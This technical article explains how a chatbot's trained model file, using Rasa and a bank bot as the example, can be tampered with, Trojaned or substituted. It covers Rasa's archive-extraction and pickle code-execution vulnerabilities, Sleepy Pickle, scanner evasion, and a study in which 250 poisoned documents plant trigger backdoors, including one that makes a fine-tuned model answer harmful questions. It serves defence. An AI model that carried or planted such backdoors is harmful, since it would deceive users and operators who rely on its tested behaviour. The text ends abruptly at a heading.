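# Protecting a chatbot's trained model file against tampering, Trojans and substitution

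## How a chatbot becomes a model file, and three ways to compromise it

A chatbot's model file stores the result of its training, and the chatbot loads it to run. Developers supply example messages, example conversations and settings. A training program turns these into weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its answers, and saves the weights in a file with a vocabulary and the settings. Even if the developers checked every line of the source material, their checks no longer cover the bot customers are using if someone later changes or replaces the file.

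Security engineers say a file has integrity if it is exactly what its maker produced. All software needs integrity, but model files need it even more because their contents are hard to inspect. A programmer can read source code and follow what it will do, while a neural network's behaviour is spread across its weights, where nobody can yet reliably find a harmful behaviour by looking. Integrity is not enough, though, because someone can slip harmful examples into the training data. The developers then build the harm into the model themselves, and the file is still exactly what they produced.

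The path from source to file is easy to follow in Rasa, an open-source framework for text and voice chatbots. This is because a Rasa project is a small folder of mostly text files, which a single command turns into an archive.

### From project folder to running service

Take a customer-service bot for a bank that can greet people, read out a balance and block a lost card. Its developer starts from the skeleton that Rasa generates for every new project. According to Rasa's *Command Line Interface*, the skeleton holds a domain file, a configuration file, two files of training data, code for custom actions, connection settings, credentials and tests. Much shortened, the domain and the training data of the bank's bot look like this:

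```
intents:                       # domain file
- greet
- check_balance
- report_lost_card
responses:
  utter_lost_card:
  - text: "Your card is blocked. For a new one, call 0808 157 0192."
actions:
- action_check_balance
- action_block_card

nlu:                           # example messages
- intent: report_lost_card
  examples: |
    - I can't find my card
    - someone stole my wallet

stories:                       # example conversations
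- story: lost card
  steps:
  - intent: report_lost_card
  - action: action_block_card
  - action: utter_lost_card
```

An intent is the category that the bot assigns to a user's message. A response is a fixed text that the bot can send. Custom actions cover whatever else the bot does. According to Rasa's *Domain*, they can call an outside service, query a database or do "just about anything". In the bank's bot, `action_block_card` acts on the card system, so a wrong choice of action can do more damage than a badly worded reply. The example messages show which wordings belong to which intent, and the example conversations, which Rasa calls stories, show which action should follow.

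The configuration file lists the components that process each message, in the order they run, and the policies that choose the next action. If a developer leaves this blank, a default pipeline splits the message at the spaces, turns words and word fragments into numerical features, and passes these to a classifier.

The developer then runs `rasa train`. Rasa checks the data for inconsistencies and builds a graph of the components, in which the output of one becomes the input of the next. A component that learns from the data can save its results, typically weights according to Rasa's *Custom Graph Components*, in its own directory. Finally, Rasa packs everything into a compressed archive, named by default after the time of training.

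Rasa's developer reference describes the archive as "containing all data to load and run the model". It holds the components' own data, the model configuration, the domain, and metadata that lets the server check whether the archive comes from too old a version of Rasa. In the forum thread *Having trouble running a trained Rasa model (.tar.gz)*, a user who unpacked an archive from June 2025 by hand found a folder of components and the metadata.

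Rasa does not save the example messages in the archive unless the developer asks, so somebody who receives only the archive cannot compare the weights with the examples that produced them. The code for custom actions is also outside the archive and runs on a separate action server. The archive may also lack the code that arranges the weights into a network. In *How to get the rasa trained model in protobuf format?*, a forum thread about Rasa 2.2.2, someone who appears to be a Rasa developer explains that they save only the training weights and that Rasa's own code defines the network. A full check of the bank's bot would therefore have to cover the archive, the installed copy of Rasa and the action code.

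An archive can also contain results from training runs older than its date suggests. If earlier models exist, Rasa retrains only the parts that have changed, and an experimental option continues training from an earlier model, by default the latest one in the folder. With that option, a compromised model may pass its flaw on to the next model.

To put the bot into service, the developer runs `rasa run`, which starts a server with the trained model. The server unpacks the archive into a temporary folder. A 2023 log that a user posted in *Failed to load ABCMeta from model storage. Resource 'train_DIETClassifier5' doesn't exist* shows this step. The server then rebuilds each component from its saved data and, according to Rasa, the configuration used in training. Unpacking and interpreting a file that a stranger may have written is itself risky, and Rasa has had two vulnerabilities in its model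 loading.

### What the classifier and the dialogue policy compute

Two neural networks make most of the bank bot's decisions. DIET, the Dual Intent and Entity Transformer (Bunk, Varshneya and colleagues, 2020), assigns the intent and extracts entities, which are details such as a name or a date.

DIET splits the message into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds one artificial token that stands for the whole sentence. Each real token becomes a list of numbers that records which word it is and which strings of up to five characters occur in it. The developer may add word vectors trained by another organisation. A two-layer transformer, a type of network that recalculates each token using the others, then processes the lists, and DIET reduces the output for the whole-sentence token to a vector of 20 numbers. Every intent also has a vector of 20 numbers. DIET scores each intent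 by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products, then selects the intent with the highest score.

Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of twenty. "I can't find my card" becomes (0.9, 0.2), and the vectors for `report_lost_card` and `check_balance` are (1.0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8). The message scores 0.92 for `report_lost_card` and 0.25 for `check_balance`, so the bot treats it as a report of a lost card.

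Training adjusts the weights so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = -\left\langle S^{+} - \log\left(e^{S^{+}} + \sum e^{S^{-}}\right)\right\rangle$$

Here S⁺ is the score of the intent the developer gave as the label, each S⁻ is the score of a wrong intent used for contrast, and the angle brackets denote the average over all examples. The loss falls as the labelled intent's score rises relative to the others. The formula includes no check that the label is right, so a message falsely labelled by an attacker changes the weights by the same rule as a correctly labelled one.

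Even an untampered DIET model makes mistakes. On the hardest of their three data sets, which contains requests to a home assistant under 64 intents, Bunk and colleagues' best version of the joint model scored 90.18 per cent, so it assigned roughly one message in ten to the wrong intent. An odd reply from the bank's bot is therefore weak evidence of compromise. Ordinary error is the likelier explanation, which makes tampering harder to notice.

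The dialogue policy, which chooses the chatbot's next action, is a network called TED (Transformer Embedding Dialogue). *Voice-Based Smart Assistant System for Vehicles using RASA* (2023) describes TED as Rasa's default learned policy. Vlasov, Mosig and Nichol designed it for conversations that go off topic (*Dialogue Transformers*, 2019). In their example, a shop's bot asks a customer to confirm a payment, the customer first asks about credit from an old refund, and the bot has to deal with that question before returning to the order.

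For each turn of the conversation so far, TED receives the intent and entities of the user's message, the bot's own actions, and the slots, which store facts about the user or the task. A transformer weights each earlier turn by its relevance to the current decision. TED reduces the result to 20 numbers, scores every possible action in the way DIET scores intents, and selects the highest. Its training loss also has the same form as DIET's. On MultiWOZ, a public collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant, TED picked the recorded action 73 per cent of the time in its best set-up. Vlasov and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the data, since in most situations more than one action would have been correct.

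In the usual modular arrangement, TED receives only the intent and entities that earlier components extracted, not the customer's words. A hidden behaviour that responds to a particular phrase would therefore normally be in DIET or the components that feed it. A hidden behaviour in TED could respond to a pattern of turns, such as three balance requests followed by a lost card. A tester who tries strange phrases one at a time would never produce that pattern.

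### What a person can still read

The domain and the configuration stay readable after training. Anyone who opens the archive can read the lists of intents and actions and the wording of every response. Training doesn't turn the responses into weights. Rasa's training command has a trial mode that reports whether the model needs retraining. Even if it doesn't, according to Rasa's documentation, the developer may have to run the training command again to update the responses.

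The example messages and conversations cannot be read in the trained networks. Before training, a colleague can read "someone stole my wallet" in the file and object if it has the wrong label. After training, that line remains in the networks only as its effect on a great many weights, mixed with the effects of all the other examples. A reviewer who has only the bank bot's archive can read every fixed reply but cannot tell by reading the archive when the bot will send it.

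### When the bot runs on a large language model

Rasa has moved on from this design and now files the documentation of its open-source 3.x framework as legacy material. Its main documentation omits intents from the contents of a domain, and people building an "NLU-based assistant" have to use a separate page (NLU, natural language understanding, is Rasa's term for the half that classifies intents). In CALM, the company's newer design, a large language model interprets the user's message, and flows written by the developer govern what the bot does next. The older components remain. One component in the current code reference, under Rasa's *nlu-meta-intent-featurizer*, extends DIET, and the later edition of Rasa's *Model Storage* keeps the same three ways of loading a trained archive: from disk, from a web server and from cloud storage.

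A developer who builds a chatbot directly on a large language model usually downloads base weights rather than training the main network. A company or research group has trained these weights on far more text than the developer could review. The developer may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own examples. Fine-tuning produces either a new full set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the server applies on top of the base. The weights come with tokenizer settings, which determine how text breaks into the units the model processes, and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The software company Splunk lists weights or adapter files, tokenizer files, metadata and a text file with the prompt template among the files its own fine-tuning tool produces.

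Less of this bot's behaviour can be read in advance than with the bank's Rasa bot, because the model composes its answers and need not have a list of fixed responses. The tokenizer settings and the chat template are text, but editing them changes what the model receives without altering its weights, so a check that covers only the weights would miss the edit. Most of what the bot runs on also comes from outside the organisation, a dependence that a small Rasa bot can avoid. Bunk and colleagues found that DIET beat the previous best system on their hardest data set even without ready-made word vectors, so the bank could train its classifier entirely on examples that its own staff had read.

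### Tampering, Trojans and substitution

Tampering is any unauthorised change to a model file. Suppose someone with access to the bank's storage opens the archive and replaces the telephone number in the lost-card response with their own. The model's weights stay the same, but the bot then sends the false number to everyone who reports a lost card. The first customer who compares it with the number on the bank's website can expose the fraud.

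A Trojan, which many researchers call a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen input, its trigger. To Trojanize a model is to give it such a behaviour by any means. Suppose a fraudster trading as "Harrow Recovery" gets complaints that mention this name into the bank's training data with the label `check_balance`. If the model learns this association, the bot handles ordinary complaints properly, but when a customer writes that Harrow Recovery has their card, the bot gives them their balance and the card stays open. The archive's integrity is intact, because nobody has changed it since the bank's own training command produced it, but it contains a Trojan.

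Substitution means replacing the intended model file, or the model being served, with another. The replacement need not contain anything hostile. For example, an attacker might restore last year's archive, made by the bank's own developers, because the telephone number in it now belongs to somebody else. The chatbot would then give customers the wrong number.

These definitions overlap, because tampering concerns what someone did to a file, a Trojan concerns how a model behaves, and substitution concerns which model is in place. If the attacker trains a complete copy of the bank's bot with the Harrow Recovery trigger in it and stores the copy under the original's name, that is a substitution, and the new file carries a Trojan. Whether it is also tampering depends on what counts as the file. The bytes in that place have changed, but nobody has altered the attacker's archive since it was made.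 Recording both the substitution and the Trojan is more useful than arguing over a single label, because they call for different work. The bank can expose the swap by comparing the archive with its own record of the original, even if no one suspects a trigger. It has to test or inspect the model to learn what the swap was for.

Such comparisons use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, displays a 64-character hash for *rasa-diet-classifier / model.safetensors*, a 433-megabyte weights file from the user EndlessRecurrence that is too big for the site to display.

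A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a file using a private key. It lets others check who signed the file and whether the file has changed since. A hash alone doesn't verify the file's origin, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash next to it too.

Either tool would expose the altered telephone number, if the bank keeps its recorded hashes where the attacker can't reach them. Last year's archive would pass a signature check because the bank signed it, so the bank would also need to track which version should be running. Neither tool helps against the poisoned training data, because the bank would compute the hash and the signature when the Trojan was already in the model.

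### What each kind of access allows

An attacker's options depend on where along this path they can get in.

| Access to | What the attacker can do | What the attacker gains from the bank's bot |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Plant a Trojan, which the bank's own training then builds in | Wrong handling of chosen messages, such as a stolen card that stays open |
| Build machine | Change examples, settings, weights or the finished archive before the bank hashes or signs it | Any false behaviour, under the bank's own hash and signature; passwords and keys on the machine |
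| Storage | Tamper with the archive or substitute another | False advice to every customer, or a response that asks for their PIN |
| Download source | Deliver a substitute to every bot that fetches its model there | The same false advice across many bots; for a language-model bot, control of the base weights |
| Running server | Replace the loaded model, read its memory and settings | Immediate control of the answers; customers' conversations; the server's own credentials |

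Access to the training examples looks like the weakest position in the table, since the attacker doesn't have to break into any machine. Later file checks are also least able to catch an attack made this way.

Storage and download sources deserve attention because they can determine which model a Rasa server loads. According to Rasa's *Model Storage*, a server pointed at a folder loads the most recently trained archive there, so anyone who can write to that folder may be able to choose the bot's behaviour. A server that fetches its model from a web address requests a new one every 100 seconds by default and deploys what it receives, although the operator can limit this to a single download at start-up.

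When a Rasa server checks a web address for a new model, it sends the hash of the last model it downloaded. The server at that address replies either that nothing has changed or with a new archive and a new hash. Rasa presents this as a way to save bandwidth and computing. It can't protect against tampering because whoever controls the address supplies both the archive and the matching hash, but an operator could easily mistake it for protection.

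Credentials can leak in two ways. The cruder one takes no technical skill beyond editing text. An attacker can change a response to ask customers for their PIN and collect what they type from the conversation logs, or change it to send them to a false website. The second way exposes the operator's cloud storage keys. To load models from cloud storage, the operator puts these keys in the server's environment variables, where code running in the server's process can read them. If a hostile archive can run its own code during loading, the attacker obtains the keys and, depending on their permissions, may be able to overwrite the bank's other models too.

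An attacker who has reached the running server may be able to replace the model without touching a stored file. A reply in the forum thread *How to reload the model without restart server* describes how an operator can replace the current model through the server's web interface while the bot stays up. Rasa leaves that interface off by default, but if an operator turns it on without setting a token, the server accepts requests without a token check. After such a replacement, the bank's original archive can remain on disk with the correct hash while customers talk to a different model.

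## Rasa's two model-loading vulnerabilities

Before a Rasa server can answer users, it must unpack a model archive and interpret its contents. Attackers could exploit two flaws in this step with a malicious archive, both listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CVE-2021-41127 let an attacker use a crafted archive to overwrite the bot's files. CVE-2024-49375, made public in January 2025, let an attacker run their own code on the server.

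### An archive that writes outside its folder

An archive stores a path for each file, which tells the unpacking program where to put it. If the program doesn't check the path, the file may land outside the intended folder and replace a file of the same name there. Security engineers call this flaw Zip Slip. Rasa 2.8.9 and older versions had it, according to the company's advisory on GitHub, although an attacker could write only within certain directories. According to MITRE's *Maliciously Crafted Model Archive Can Lead To Arbitrary File Write in rasa* (2021), the bot's own directory was at risk.

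If the bank keeps its bot's example messages in that directory, an attacker who replaced them could compromise the next model too, because the bank would train it on the attacker's examples even after deleting the malicious archive.

The attack worked only if somebody loaded the archive, and the severity score in MITRE's record, 7.3 out of 10 or "high", reflects this. The score is based on an attacker who works over the network, has an ordinary account and needs another person to do something. The record rates the possible damage to integrity and availability as high and the damage to confidentiality as none, because the flaw let an attacker write files but not read them. OSV's *CVE-2021-41127* (2021) gives a score of 7.1, based on an attacker who works on the machine itself but needs no account. The flaw was in the unpacking, so the bot's choice of components made no difference.

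Rasa fixed the vulnerability in version 2.8.10. The company told operators who couldn't update to keep untrusted model files off their servers and to restrict access to the command line and the HTTP API, which lets other programs control the server.

### A model that runs code as it loads

Julian Scheid of Deutsche Telekom Security found the second flaw during a penetration test (a simulated attack) on a product built with Rasa. An attacker who could make the server load a crafted model could run code of their choice on that server, according to Telekom Security's *Rasa (un)authenticated Remote Code Execution via remote model loading (CVE-2024-49375)* (2025).

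The cause was unsafe deserialization. Serialization turns an object in a program's memory into bytes that can be saved in a file, and deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickle file contains a sequence of instructions, and Python rebuilds the object by carrying them out one after another. In *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) identify the dangerous instructions as those that import a Python function by name and those that call the function with values from the file.

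Ordinary pickle files need these instructions too, for example to rebuild a vocabulary table. But the program that reads the file calls whatever function the file names, whether it builds a table or deletes files, so whoever writes the file chooses what the server runs. The code runs during loading, before any customer has sent a message. This danger was already known by 2025, and Gilkarov and Dubin trace its public demonstration to Marco Slaviero in 2011.

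Safer formats store data without instructions. A JSON file holds text, numbers and true-or-false values, arranged in lists and under labels. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers, with the name and shape of each. Neither format can specify a function call, so a malicious file can contain wrong numbers but nothing for the loading program to execute. That program can still have bugs, as the 2021 flaw in archive handling showed.

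Rasa also adopted skops, a format for models made with the Python library scikit-learn. It is more complex because it has to rebuild Python objects. According to its change log, skops classifies the types of object in a file as trusted or untrusted, so its safety depends partly on classifying them correctly.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-49375* (2025), which reproduces Rasa's advisory, the flaw affected nine components:

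- CountVectorFeaturizer and LexicalSyntacticFeaturizer, which turn messages into numerical features
- DIETClassifier, LogisticRegressionClassifier and SklearnIntentClassifier, which assign intents
- CRFEntityExtractor, which finds entities
- TrackerFeaturizer, which prepares the conversation so far for a dialogue policy
- TEDPolicy and UnexpectedIntentTEDPolicy, which work on that conversation

Both of the bank bot's neural networks are on the list.

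A remote attack was possible only if the operator had enabled Rasa's HTTP API, which is off by default. If the operator had set up authentication, the attacker also needed a valid token. Otherwise, anyone who could reach the server could attack it. The components presumably read their files the same way however an archive arrived, so an attacker who could write to the bank's model folder may have been able to run code even with the API off.

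GitLab lists a score of 9.0, which counts as critical. Telekom Security gives 9.1 for the same set of ratings, but the standard formula yields 9.0. Under these ratings, the attacker needs no account and no help from another person, and the damage can reach beyond Rasa itself. Only the difficulty of the attack, rated high, lowers the score. The ratings apply to a server without authentication, so the risk is lower for an operator who requires a token and keeps it secure.

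### Why the fix required retraining

The fix arrived in Rasa Open Source 3.6.21 and in versions 3.8.18, 3.9.16 and 3.10.12 of Rasa Pro, the company's commercial edition. The same change had appeared in Rasa Pro 3.11.0 on 11 December 2024, five weeks before the advisory. Rasa's change log for that version lists it among the ordinary bug fixes, with no mention of an attack. Operators of the open-source edition could also miss the fix, because the change log in Rasa's older documentation ends at version 3.6.20, from April 2024.

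In all these versions, Rasa replaced pickle and a related library, joblib, with JSON, safetensors and skops. NewReleases' *pypi rasa 3.6.21* (2025) reproduces the company's warning that this was "a model breaking change". An archive from before the fix contains pickle files, but the new code is written for the new formats.

Retraining lets the bank replace its old archive without opening it, because the training command builds a new one from the bank's readable source files. If Rasa had kept the old reader for old archives, an attacker could have exploited it by sending an archive in the old format. A conversion tool would have had a similar problem, since it would have had to open the pickle files.

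Developers who had written their own versions of the nine components and changed how they save or load data had to update that code themselves. A bank that upgraded Rasa but kept a custom classifier with its own pickle-loading code could still be exposed.

The January 2025 fix also left pickle in some Rasa archives. In July 2026, Rasa Pro 3.17.3 and 3.18.0 began to reject another kind of pickled file, a search index saved inside the model by LangChain, a library for language-model applications. The index is mainly for CALM, which can use it to find the flows relevant to a message, but the document search uses it too. The new versions refuse the old file without opening it, so affected operators had to retrain their models again. Rasa doesn't report that anyone exploited these files.

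Even retraining could leave an index in the old format in place, because Rasa reuses earlier results. Until a fix in August 2026, some operators had to delete the stored data by hand before Rasa would rebuild the index.

In the same month as the index change, Rasa dropped a component that depended on the Transformers library, because a malicious model file could run code through that library too. Such updates help the bank's bot less than they help a newer bot. According to Rasa's migration guide, developers who want to keep DIET or TED after moving to Rasa Pro 3.17 have to build their own server image and are responsible for its security patches.

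### Sleepy Pickle and the scanners

Attackers who can run code on a server usually use it to steal data or reach other machines, but they can also use it to change the model. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, published in 2024 by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a technique called Sleepy Pickle, in which code in a pickle file alters a model in memory while the model loads. The code can change some of the weights or replace the functions that handle the model's input and output.

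Trail of Bits demonstrated the first method on GPT-2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI. The researchers prepared a small change to the weights that made the model treat "Drinking bleach cures the flu" as a fact while leaving its other knowledge intact. They attached this change to an ordinary copy of the model, which made the file less than 0.1 per cent larger. The code checked the computer's time zone before acting, so a tester in another country might have seen a normal model. In a second demonstration, the code recorded users' messages and released them when a message contained a secret word.

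Trail of Bits warns that a static comparison can't detect the changes to the model, because they exist only in memory. Checking against a hash of the original pickle file would still reveal that code had been added to it. But any pickle file that the same program loads can carry the code, not just the model file, so it's difficult to know which files to check. In principle, code in a featurizer's small vocabulary file in an old Rasa archive could have altered the bank's DIET classifier without changing the file that holds DIET's weights.

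The technique no longer works against the nine Rasa components, which have stopped saving their data with pickle, but pickle remained common elsewhere. Gilkarov and Dubin cite an estimate that about 55 per cent of models in Hugging Face repositories used pickle-based formats.

A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them and looks for suspicious ones. Hugging Face runs such a scanner alongside an antivirus program. Gilkarov and Dubin reported in March 2025 that the site marked suspicious files as unsafe but still let people download them. They also summarised work by Peng Zhou, who found four ways to avoid the site's warnings. In some cases the scanner didn't examine the relevant content, and in others the harmful step was in a library or a second file that the scanner didn't treat as suspicious.

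Another defence is a restricted loader, which carries out the instructions but allows only approved functions. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks, made restricted loading its default in version 2.6. Its developers announced this in *BC-Breaking Change*, citing a case in which an intern at ByteDance put attack code into saved models. How well a restricted loader protects depends on its list of approved functions. Hung and colleagues, whose tests Gilkarov and Dubin also report, examined nine restricted loaders and found that one company's list still allowed functions that could run arbitrary code. They concluded that loading is likely to be safe if the loader restricts both the library and the exact function.

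Gilkarov and Dubin propose a stricter loader that also checks the values passed to each function and can recover the harmless parts of a compromised file. They report that it disarmed every attack in their own tests, including real malware from Hugging Face. But Trail of Bits calls scanners and restricted loaders ineffective against a dedicated attacker.

A scanner's warning is still a good reason to reject a file, but a clean result is weak evidence that the file is safe, because scanners miss some attacks and don't check how the weights behave. An operator who can choose a file format that contains no instructions has less need of either tool.

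### How a running server chooses its model

None of these repairs stops a server from loading a model that is in the right format but behaves wrongly. An attacker could use a fully updated version of Rasa to train a copy of the bank's bot with the Harrow Recovery trigger. The archive would contain no pickle files or attack code, and a patched server would load it. The bank therefore has to control how its server selects which archive to load, and Rasa provides four routes.

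By default, the server loads the most recently trained archive in a local folder. In July 2023 Rasa fixed a bug that could make the server skip the newest archive if someone had changed the owner or permissions of a file. An older model would then have answered customers, perhaps the one with the abandoned telephone number.

The operator can name an exact file instead, which is safer. But before version 3.10.20, released in April 2025, Rasa Pro 3.10 loaded the latest model in the default folder if the named file didn't exist. Mistyping the name or deleting the approved archive was enough to put a different model into service. Now the command fails, so the operator learns that the named file is missing.

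The second route is a model server, which the bot checks for a new archive at regular intervals. The operator writes the server's address into a settings file, so anyone who can edit that file can point the bot to a different server. Rasa's examples use plain HTTP addresses, so the bot cannot confirm that it has reached the right server. An attacker who controls the connection could supply a different archive and restore the original a few minutes later. An investigator who checked the model server afterwards would find the correct file.

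With cloud storage, the operator gives the archive's name when starting the bot, and the server downloads and deploys whatever is stored under that name. Anyone who can overwrite the stored file can therefore substitute a model. The server's environment variables specify which storage area to use, so anyone who can change them can point the server at a different one. Substitution can also happen by accident. Rasa requires archives to sit at the top level of the storage area, so two teams that share one could overwrite each other's model by choosing the same file name.

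The last route is an HTTP API request that replaces the running model. In the forum thread *How to run training and replace current RASA model from python script*, one user describes uploading an archive to the server by file transfer and then sending a request with its path. The sender can also specify the address of a model server. Anyone with permission to send the request can therefore load a model that was never in the bank's storage.

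A busy Rasa server can run several worker processes that share the incoming messages. According to Rasa's current API documentation, since Rasa Pro 3.19 a request to replace the model changes it only in the worker that receives the request. Two customers could then talk to different models at the same time, and a tester might reach only the workers that still have the original. Rasa advises running a single worker if the operator wants to change models while the bot is running. The server's status page gives the process number of the worker that answered, so a tester who checks it can tell the workers apart.

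### How far Rasa's advice goes

In its 2025 advisory, Rasa recommended four temporary measures for operators who couldn't upgrade at once: turning on authentication, limiting who can use the API, loading models only from trusted sources, and checking hashes. These measures are worth keeping after the upgrade because they also help protect against models that are well formed but have the wrong contents.

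Authentication keeps strangers from sending a request to replace the model, but it can't stop an employee with a valid token or a thief who has stolen one. Rasa's open-source API documentation describes two authentication methods. The simpler is a shared token, which every client sends as part of the web address. Servers often log full addresses, so more people may be able to read the token than the bank intended.

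The other method uses signed tokens that contain a user name and a role. An "admin" can use every function of the API, while a "user" can use conversation-specific functions only on their own conversations. This suits the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its job requires. The bank could give its website the "user" role and reserve the "admin" role for the program that deploys new models.

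Rasa also announced in the advisory that a future release of Rasa Pro would no longer let operators switch on the API without authentication. Its documentation for version 3.19, from August 2026, still offers authentication and a firewall as alternatives. That version does require authentication for the model service behind Studio, the company's graphical tool for building bots. But this service is separate from the API, and its web interface stays open when used with older editions of Studio. A bank that doesn't need the API should leave it off, which closes the fourth route but not the other three.

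A trusted source, as Rasa uses the term, could be the operator's own build pipeline, the automated system that trains and tests each new version. This is good advice as long as only the pipeline can write to its archive storage. If developers can also upload models by hand, the server can't distinguish their files from the pipeline's. Following the advice also makes the pipeline a more attractive target, since all its output will be trusted.

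Hash checks can detect changes made to the archive between training and use, while it is stored or sent over a network. Rasa recommends these checks, but its page on model storage describes no setting that makes the server perform them, so the bank has to arrange them. A deployment program could download the archive, compare its hash with the one the pipeline recorded for the approved version and, if they match, start the server with the exact path of the file.

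Regular polling defeats this arrangement because the server fetches and deploys new archives without waiting for the deployment program. The bank would have to turn polling off or run the check on the model server's side, which would leave the transfer to the bot unchecked. Even with a local file, somebody could swap the archive after it is checked but before it is loaded. Digital signatures don't prevent this unless the server loads exactly the bytes it has verified.

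None of the four measures helps against the mislabelled complaints about Harrow Recovery, because the trusted pipeline itself would build that Trojan into the model.

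## Poisoned training examples: the 250-document experiment

To plant the Harrow Recovery Trojan, the fraudster needs the bank to train on false examples, an attack called poisoning. The difficulty depends partly on how many examples it takes. Researchers studying large language models had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they should be harder to poison.

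In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported the opposite in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

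### Seventy-two models and one trigger

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

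Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model that learns from these documents writes normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then produces gibberish. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training. Many other hidden behaviours, such as writing insecure code, can be measured only after further training.

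The experiment measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 is roughly what you would get by choosing evenly among 50 tokens at each step. Each model continued 300 clean excerpts, once with the trigger added and once without. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded and the attack counted as a success.

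With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for all four sizes. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Anthropic's charts show that 250 documents affected the smallest model least. The 7-billion and 13-billion models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest needed roughly 150 to 250. So the number needed isn't exactly constant, but the larger models were no harder to poison.

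### Why the count matters more than the percentage

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totalled 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with an attack that needs 0.1 per cent of the training data, the share used in an earlier experiment that Souly and colleagues cite.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents needed to reach 0.1 per cent |
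|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

One person could put 250 pages on the web, but getting 155,000 pages into a dataset unnoticed would take much more work. As developers collect more text, attackers have more places to plant a document but don't need to plant more of them.

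The researchers tested a wider range of poisoning percentages with Pythia, a public model whose developers released copies from different stages of its training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter version with examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

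The attack took more poisoned examples when many of them were packed close together. A model's weights change after each batch of examples, and Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the trigger takes a certain number of these changes. When they used batches containing only poisoned examples, the attack took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one attack under one set of conditions.

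### Fine-tuning, and what clean training removes

Most chatbot developers fine-tune an existing model, so they have more to learn from the fine-tuning experiments. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

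They got the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

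As *k* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100 per cent, almost regardless of *n*. Reaching an 80 per cent success rate on a dataset 100 times larger takes only about a sixth more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so it is best read as a summary of their experiments. The learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the weights, mattered far more than dataset size. Cutting it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

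Ordinary tests would not have exposed the Trojan. One Llama model, whose 1,000 training examples included 100 poisoned ones, refused every harmful question when the question lacked the trigger and answered 96 per cent of them when it was included. The model also scored 75 per cent on a set of easy science questions, compared with 50 per cent for a model fine-tuned without any poison, so a developer choosing between the two by their test scores would have picked the poisoned one.

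Further training on clean data weakened the Trojans. In Pythia, the switch to German faded slowly. The model also stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger, which made the Trojan harder to discover by accident. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

Training on German questions with English answers weakened the planted behaviour fastest. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training nearly eliminated the behaviour in Pythia. But the researchers could write these examples because they knew what they had planted, which a bank that suspects an unknown kind of Trojan would not. Hidden behaviour may also be harder to remove from larger models, as Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment suggested in 2024.

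### What the attacker still has to achieve

Gibberish is less harmful than most things an attacker might want, but it could still put a chatbot out of service. Anthropic suggests that someone could place the trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve the page. It is unclear whether the same pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviour such as inserting flaws into code. Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack, which would require a poisoned document to enter the training data and its effect to survive all the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

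An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, since an attacker who could get one page included for certain could make that page longer. This is a fair objection to treating 250 as an alarming number in itself.

Still, access isn't always difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text taken from Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common public training dataset. That is well over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data. They also note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less.

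### Poisoning a chatbot by talking to it

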